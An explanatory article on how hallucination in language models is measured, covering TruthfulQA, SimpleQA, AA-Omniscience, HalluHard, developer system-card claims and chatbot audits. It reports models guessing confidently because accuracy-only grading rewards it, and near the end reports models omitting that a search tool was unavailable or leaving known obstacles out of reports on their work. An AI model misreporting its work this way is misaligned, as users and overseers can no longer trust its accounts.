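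An automatic judge probably accounts for much of this discrepancy. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to predict human ratings of truthfulness, and it was usually about 90% accurate on models not seen in training. In a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Evans, Lin and Hilton reported that their automatic measures overestimated InstructGPT. Its long answers usually mentioned something relevant, so they looked informative, and its caveats resembled those in truthful training examples. Some caveats were themselves false, such as a claim that an answer depends on unrelated factors.

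Evans and colleagues say that OpenAI's late January 2022 paper used the automatic judge, so the announcement's figures probably did too. The preprint's acknowledgements thank Evans and Lin for pointing out that the automatic measures overstated the gains. Evans and colleagues still credited OpenAI's fine-tuned models with large improvements over GPT-3. Selecting questions against GPT-3 explains little of InstructGPT's gain, which was only a couple of percentage points smaller on questions not selected that way.

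### Shortcuts and leaked questions

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, in which a model picks from a list of true and false answers. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a simple decision tree could choose correctly almost 80% of the time without seeing the question, using only patterns in the options. Evans and colleagues responded with a revised version with two options per question. Models scored similarly on both versions, which suggests that they had not relied on those patterns. InstructGPT's scores in the table come from written answers, so this flaw does not affect them.

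TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have learned them in training, and this is hard to rule out. A model that had memorized the answers would score well without becoming more truthful about anything else. Lin and colleagues warned that a high score would not show that a model is truthful in specialized subjects, long texts or extended conversations.

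### SimpleQA and abstention

TruthfulQA scores informativeness separately from truthfulness, but many knowledge tests report only accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows what accuracy alone leaves out by comparing two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that each have one right answer. The last three rows of the table below are calculated from the first three.

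| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 54% | 76% |
| Score with 1 point off per wrong answer | −4 | −51 |
| Score with 3 points off per wrong answer | −56 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, answers slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes far more errors. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, the scores per 100 questions are 24 − 75*k* for o4-mini and 22 − 26*k* for gpt-5-thinking-mini, so the newer model leads whenever *k* is above about 0.04. It could also have matched o4-mini's accuracy by guessing correctly on only 4% of the questions it declined.

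Penalized scores have the same weakness as CRAG's truthfulness score. With 1 point off per wrong answer, a model that declined every question would beat both of these, so penalized scores also need to be reported with an answer rate.

### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because the most influential tests reward it. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and an abstention earns 0, the expected score from answering is

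p − k(1 − p).

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, or when

p > k / (1 + k).

Accuracy-only grading sets *k* to 0, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. For example, a model that knows nothing about a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, which is still better than the certain zero for "I don't know". Larger penalties raise the break-even confidence:

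| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% |
| 1 | Above 50% |
| 3 | Above 75% |
| 9 | Above 90% |

The paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, although its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit for an abstention, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They argue that adding a few more hallucination tests would do little while most other tests still reward guessing. They propose changing the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions. A single model could then do well at every threshold by adjusting when it answers.

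The paper also explains why base models produce false statements even if their training text contains no errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Supplying a text that contains the fact removes this problem. If the text lacks the fact, the incentive to guess returns, and Kalai and colleagues note that their argument about grading also applies to systems that search for documents.

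### How far the argument goes

The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how much of the guessing by deployed models comes from benchmark scoring. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules and compare the results. Developers may also prefer models that answer for other reasons, such as customers' dislike of frequent refusals, which new scoring rules would not remove.

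OpenAI produced a model that abstained on half the SimpleQA questions while accuracy-only tests were still the norm, so reducing guessing does not require reforming the benchmarks first. But that model came second on accuracy, which is the disadvantage that Kalai and colleagues describe.

A confidence threshold also works only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Later training can weaken this calibration, and the paper does not establish whether existing models would follow a stated threshold correctly.

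No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, because an invented drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title, and needless refusals make a model less useful. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty varies, but argue that an explicit threshold is still fair even if it is somewhat arbitrary. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers, requests for clarification and differences in how serious errors are.

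### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of this kind. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built it from 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it omits the penalty. Another language model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

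The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 point. The benchmark's hallucination rate is a version of the rate among responses that are not correct:

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

A model with modest knowledge can therefore have a very low hallucination rate if it usually declines to answer when it doesn't know. The table uses accuracy and hallucination rates from Jackson and colleagues, who published the first results in November 2025. The other columns follow from those two figures.

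| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate is less than a third of GPT-5's. But when either model gives an answer that is clearly right or wrong, it is wrong slightly more than half the time. Haiku's rate is lower because it gives far fewer such answers. This could be useful in a system that searches for a source whenever the model declines to answer, but it does not make Haiku's answers more trustworthy than GPT-5's.

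More extreme cases have appeared since. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that Grok 4.20 set a record for avoiding hallucinations on this benchmark while scoring well below the leading models on general ability.

The hallucination rate and the main score can also rise together. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 overall, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. It answered more often when it was uncertain. Since the main score rose, its share of correct answers must have grown by more than its share of incorrect ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

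Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision, shows the same trade-off among much stronger models. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest main score, but Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Main score | Accuracy | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
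| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers and about 17 more wrong answers than Carbon. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. Otherwise, Carbon is better. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its main score was at most 46, so it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

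In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best main score, 4.8. The best score has since risen to 54, even though the revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Comparing one model's old score with another's new score would therefore be unfair to the newer model.

Artificial Analysis publishes only a tenth of the original question set to limit the risk of leaks. Models trained on the published questions should do better on them than on the private ones. Across 86 models tested for the revision, the average main score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so leaks do not seem to have inflated scores in general.

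### The same model with and without a text

A model's knowledge score can be a poor guide to its faithfulness. Gemini 3 Pro's preview version had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 56%, in an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis. Yet on Vectara's longer articles, Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was about four times that of the leading model. GPT-5, by contrast, gave wrong answers to about half of the AA-Omniscience questions but came third of 15 on FACTS Grounding.

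These comparisons vary both the questions and whether a text is provided. HalluHard, a benchmark by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, tests models on the same opening questions with and without web search. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it.

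HalluHard also distinguishes citing a source that does not exist from making a claim that the cited source does not support. The second error is much closer to closed-domain hallucination. In Claude Opus 4.5's answers to the research questions, search reduced the rate of nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7% and the rate of unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%, so even with search the model still often attributed claims to real documents that did not support them.

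## Developers' reports and audits of deployed systems

Developers report hallucination results for their own models in launch announcements and system cards, the safety documents they publish with a release. Outside groups test the finished products, which usually search for their own sources. Both kinds of results are closer to everyday use than laboratory tests are, but few measure whether an answer keeps to a supplied text.

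### GPT-4's 29-point improvement

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports closed-domain hallucinations separately from open-domain ones, in which the model confidently states something false without reference to any input text. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. OpenAI did not publish the scores themselves or describe the closed-domain prompts.

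If the score is the share of answers without a hallucination, a 29-point gain means that GPT-3.5 must have hallucinated in at least 29% of its closed-domain answers, even though the scores themselves are missing. That minimum is higher than the 21% OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT, an older model. A harder test or a stricter judge is a more likely explanation than a decline in faithfulness, so readers cannot treat the two results as a trend.

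The relative reduction remains unknown. A 29-point fall would remove 97% of the hallucinated answers if the starting rate were 30%, but only 48% if it were 60%. PC Gamer's *New ChatGPT bot is out, promises to hallucinate less* reported the result as "29% better", which would be the relative reduction only if GPT-3.5 had hallucinated in every answer. The article also explained "closed-domain" as answering within a specific subject area, which is the other meaning of the term.

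OpenAI trained GPT-4 specifically against closed-domain hallucination, using examples that GPT-4 itself produced:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 reads the prompt and the answer and lists all the hallucinations.
3. If it finds any, it rewrites the answer without them.
4. It checks the new answer. If it finds no hallucinations, OpenAI keeps the original and the rewrite as a pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

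The pairs went into the reward model's training data, and the model learned to prefer the rewritten answers. This trained against hallucination much more directly than InstructGPT's method, in which contractors could penalize invented details only if they noticed them.

Training removes the hallucinations that GPT-4 can detect, and OpenAI also used GPT-4 as one of the judges, so the evaluation can overstate the improvement. Suppose a model hallucinates in 30% of its answers, and GPT-4 can detect this in 21% but not in the other 9%. If training cuts the detectable cases to 7% and leaves the rest unchanged, the rate GPT-4 measures falls by two-thirds, from 21% to 7%, while the true rate falls by less than half, from 30% to 16%. OpenAI also used human evaluations, which could have exposed such a gap, but it did not report their results separately.

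### Claims for later models

Most of OpenAI's later claims are about factual correctness. The table compares the GPT-4 test with three newer ones.

| Model | Prompts | Unit | Baseline | Judge | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Restrict the model to a given text | Score on internal tests | Latest GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 and people | Support in the text |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (2025) | Resemble ChatGPT conversations | Claims and whole responses | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Language model with web access | Factual correctness |
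| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Requests about a supplied document | Whole answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | Support in the document, and usefulness |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Conversations that users flagged for errors | Whole responses | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not named | Factual correctness |

GPT-5.2 shows how much a relative claim can leave out. According to AINews, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Thinking gave responses with errors 30% less often than GPT-5.1 Thinking. Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2, Touting Fewer Hallucinations in 'Thinking' Variant* puts the reduction in factual errors at 38%. Aigazine gives absolute rates, which it takes from OpenAI's system card:

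| Measure | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Change from GPT-5.1 | Change from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% | −0.7 points (−47%) | −0.3 points (−27%) |
| Responses with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% | −3.0 points (−34%) | −1.5 points (−21%) |

Out of 100 such questions, GPT-5.2 would answer about 94 without a major error, about three more than GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so using it as the baseline makes GPT-5.2's improvement look larger. Compared with GPT-5, the improvement is only about half as many points. Neither 30% nor 38% matches the reductions in the table, so the announcements may have used different prompts or a different way of counting.

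Later claims are harder to interpret without the underlying rates. Catenaa's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Targets AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that errors fell by 26.8% with web search and by 19.7% without it in GPT-5.3 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. AI Tools Verified's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026) reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. The rate could have fallen from 20% of claims to 9.5%, or from 0.4% to 0.19%. Multiplying the successive reductions would give a valid estimate of total progress only if OpenAI had used the same prompts and judge each time.

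A model can also make more errors because it makes more claims. Techzine reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, the 2025 reasoning model o3 made more claims overall, and so made more correct and more incorrect ones. OpenAI did not know why.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the new response contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user reported. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. The rates appear only in a chart, and OpenAI warns against reading them as rates in ordinary use, because it chose conversations especially likely to produce hallucinations.

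The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, a relative reduction of 66%, but does not name the test. If these figures come from the flagged conversations, neither is the rate a typical user would see.

Choosing prompts on which earlier models failed can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each make errors on 10% of prompts, but mostly different ones. On prompts that users flagged because of the old model's errors, the old model will tend to fail again and the new one will usually succeed, even though they are equally accurate overall. TruthfulQA's selection of questions put GPT-3 at a similar disadvantage. OpenAI does not specify which earlier models produced the flagged conversations, so the size of this effect on GPT-5.6 Sol is unclear.

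An update can make a model less factually accurate. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on October 29 to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its answers to a set of health questions were about 12% shorter. If its answers in the factual tests were also shorter, longer answers cannot explain the increase in errors.

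### Who still measures the use of a supplied text

The open-domain test in the GPT-4 card also relied on data that users or reviewers had flagged as false, and OpenAI has kept that kind of test. The hallucination sections of its later cards, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list only a test on cases flagged by users. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes OpenAI's public page of safety results, where "hallucinations" means factual errors.

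OpenAI reports results on tasks with supplied files, but these results measure success at the whole task. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5% and 91%. The lower figure would apply if it always failed the remaining questions, and the higher one if every question were equally hard (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). This range does not give a hallucination rate, because an attempt could also fail through an arithmetic mistake or an abstention.

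A legal test in the same announcement, Harvey LAB-AA, comes closer. It requires the model to find facts across several documents, and a submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But a submission also fails if it misses any of the assignment's requirements, so a higher pass rate could reflect more complete work as well as fewer factual errors.

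*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists "factual hallucinations" and "input hallucinations" as separate failures. Anthropic describes hallucination in a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Without a rate for each kind of hallucination, a reader cannot tell whether the model became more faithful to supplied texts, more accurate from memory or both.

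Google has the clearest public measure of the three, FACTS Grounding, which gives every model the same documents. VentureBeat explains that the wider FACTS suite separates "contextual factuality", about provided data, from "world knowledge factuality", about information from memory or the web. The blog joshuaberkowitz.us reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than earlier versions on the suite's search test and 35% fewer on its memory test. But on FACTS Grounding it scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.0% against 74.2%. In the same relative terms, its failures there rose by 20%, from 25.8% to 31.0%.

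Google has published a benchmark but does not necessarily report a hallucination rate for every product. Werth's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns* criticizes the company for withholding that model's rate while putting Gemini into Search, Gmail and Android.

Customers choosing between GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 for work with documents cannot rely on developers' claims of improvement. Each developer uses its own prompts, unit of measurement and baseline, and an improvement over a company's previous model does not show how the new model compares with its competitors.

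### HalluHard: does the source support the claim?

In the *HalluHard* benchmark, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) compare models from different developers on the same 950 opening questions, each with two follow-ups. They tell the models to cite a source for each factual claim.

For the questions on law, research and medicine, the judge extracts individual claims from the answers and searches for the cited sources. Unlike some earlier systems, which read only the snippets in search results, it can fetch whole web pages and PDFs. It then checks whether the cited source exists with the right details and whether its content supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions and labels the response as a whole.

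Fan and colleagues' rates for the research questions can be used to separate claims with a bad reference from claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates, assuming that those rates all cover the same claims.

| Model | Bad reference | All hallucinated claims | Real source, but claim unsupported | Unsupported, as a share of claims with a real source |
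|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 75.3% | 47.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 52.6% | 46.2% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 84.0% | 45.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 24% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models, but for GPT-5.2 Thinking it barely changed the share of claims citing a real source that did not support them. A user who only checked whether the links worked would have missed most of the remaining hallucinations, about 88% for GPT-5.2 Thinking (46.2 of every 52.6) and 76% for Claude (22.6 of every 29.6).

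The choice of sources may partly explain why GPT-5.2 did worse than Claude. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved, so a model might have made a detailed claim about a paper after seeing only a short extract.

The benefit of search varied by subject. It cut both models' rates by slightly more points on the medical questions than on the research questions. But with search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate on the legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's rate on the programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. The overall averages combine different units, because the programming rate is per response and the others are per claim. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 38.2% across all four subjects, but 45.7% across the three measured per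 claim.

In the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates also tended to rise as the model answered follow-up questions, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first answer appeared again later. The model receives the whole conversation each time, so its earlier mistakes become part of the text it works from. A closed-domain test with one question per document cannot detect this effect.

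### How far to trust the HalluHard rates

The judge's accuracy on these tasks is uncertain. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. In 92.5% of cases they agreed on whether the source supported the claim, and the judge agreed with their consensus in 87.9%. That is a good result for difficult material, but it comes from one subject and only ten responses.

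Sampling is a smaller concern. Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the three citation-based subjects and took up to five claims from each response, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject. This limit keeps a model that gives long answers from contributing many more claims than one that gives short answers. If the claims were independent, a rate of 30% would have a 95% margin of error of about ±2.3 points. The real margin is wider because up to 15 claims come from the same conversation. If all the claims in a conversation were right or wrong together, it would be about ±9 points.

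HalluHard is also deliberately hard, so its rates do not represent ordinary use. Half the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. In a separate test with short questions, models often guessed about obscure artworks and papers but tended to decline to answer about invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually been exposed to some trace of an obscure item, which makes it more likely to guess. An audit that asked only about invented items could therefore make a product look more cautious than it is.

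Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from an earlier audit of specialist products, *Hallucination-free? Assessing the reliability of leading AI legal research tools* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025). The borrowed questions include bar exam questions and questions about legal rules and changes in the law. Fan and colleagues added 50 questions modelled on past California bar exams and tested general-purpose models on the set. Their results cannot be used to estimate how often the specialist tools hallucinate, because those tools search their own legal databases.

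Fan and colleagues caution that closed-domain tests may not cleanly measure a model's tendency to hallucinate, because they also measure how well it follows the instruction to use only the given text. The earlier experiments with "use only the text" prompts support this, since the instruction strongly affected whether models answered from memory. But the two abilities are hard to separate in practice, and a person who asks what a lease requires gets an equally useless answer whether the model failed to understand the restriction or ignored it.

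### Answers that change from day to day

An audit that asks each question only once can also make a chatbot look more reliable than it is, because its answers may change from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff labelled the answers by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions.

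Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation about the more sensitive subjects. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A few responses were clearly inconsistent, including one in which the model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Repetition matters because a chatbot's measured error rate can vary by chance from day to day. Suppose a chatbot always answers 16 of 22 questions correctly, always gets 2 wrong and gets the other 4 wrong half the time. Its average error rate is 18% (4 ÷ 22), but on a single day it could get anywhere from 2 to 6 questions wrong, or 9% to 27%. Two equally reliable chatbots could therefore look very different, and an apparent improvement after an update could be due to chance.

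Full Fact's test collected daily answers to 22 questions for ten weeks, or about 1,500 answers per chatbot. This gives a precise estimate for those questions but little information about others, because the answers cover only 22 subjects. The test is therefore better at measuring consistency than at estimating how often chatbots are wrong in general.

Full Fact did not supply a source text, so its factuality scores do not measure faithfulness. A user would see the same outdated benefit rate whether the chatbot searched and found an old page, misread a current one or answered from memory.

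### Separating retrieval failures from unfaithful answers

When a system finds its own sources, a wrong answer can result from a retrieval failure, the model's unfaithfulness to the retrieved text, or both. Suppose a user asks when the Forth Bridge opened. If the search returns a page that wrongly gives 1895 and the model repeats it, the answer is faithful and the error comes from retrieval. If the search returns a correct page and the model replies 1909, the answer is unfaithful.

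Fan and colleagues exclude retrieval errors from their definition of hallucination, but many audits score only whether the final answer is right. Let r be the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the correct answer. Let e₁ be the error rate on those questions and e₀ the error rate on the rest. The overall error rate is

E = r·e₁ + (1 − r)·e₀.

Two systems with the same overall rate can have opposite problems. Here each answers 1,000 questions:

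| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the retrieved text | 900 questions | 980 questions |
| Wrong answers to those questions | 36 (4%) | 108 (11%) |
| Correct answer not in the retrieved text | 100 questions | 20 questions |
| Wrong answers to those questions | 80 (80%) | 8 (40%) |
| Overall error rate | 11.6% | 11.6% |

System A mostly needs better retrieval, or a model that declines to answer when retrieval fails. System B already retrieves the right text almost every time, so it needs a model that uses the text more faithfully. With perfect retrieval and unchanged model behavior, A would be wrong 4% of the time and B 11%.

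To make this separation, an auditor has to save the passages the model received. One group of raters, who don't see the model's reply, then decides whether the passages contain the correct answer. Another group checks each claim in the reply against the passages. The second check is necessary because e₁ and e₀ count only wrong answers. They can include answers copied faithfully from a mistaken page, and they leave out correct answers that the model gave from memory.

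The auditor can also test the model without the search, by asking the same questions with complete passages and then with passages that have the answer removed, as in *FaithEval*. If the model makes errors with the complete passages, they cannot be due to the search. The error rate with the incomplete passages shows how often the model guesses when the search fails.

Outsiders often cannot check a commercial product's claims against what the model read, because the product shows its citations but not everything it retrieved. HalluHard's two checks are a practical substitute, but they compare a claim with the full cited source instead. If a model cites a paper it could not open and correctly guesses the paper's finding, the claim passes, though it would fail a strict closed-domain test.

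Developers can see the retrieved text and can also disable the search. In one test, OpenAI gave models tasks that normally require a search, but without a working search tool, and measured how often the final message failed to mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times that of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's text does not give either rate, so the rates could be 50% and 5%, or 1% and 0.1%.

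According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If a model doesn't mention that it couldn't open a document, the user may think an answer from the model's memory came from the document.
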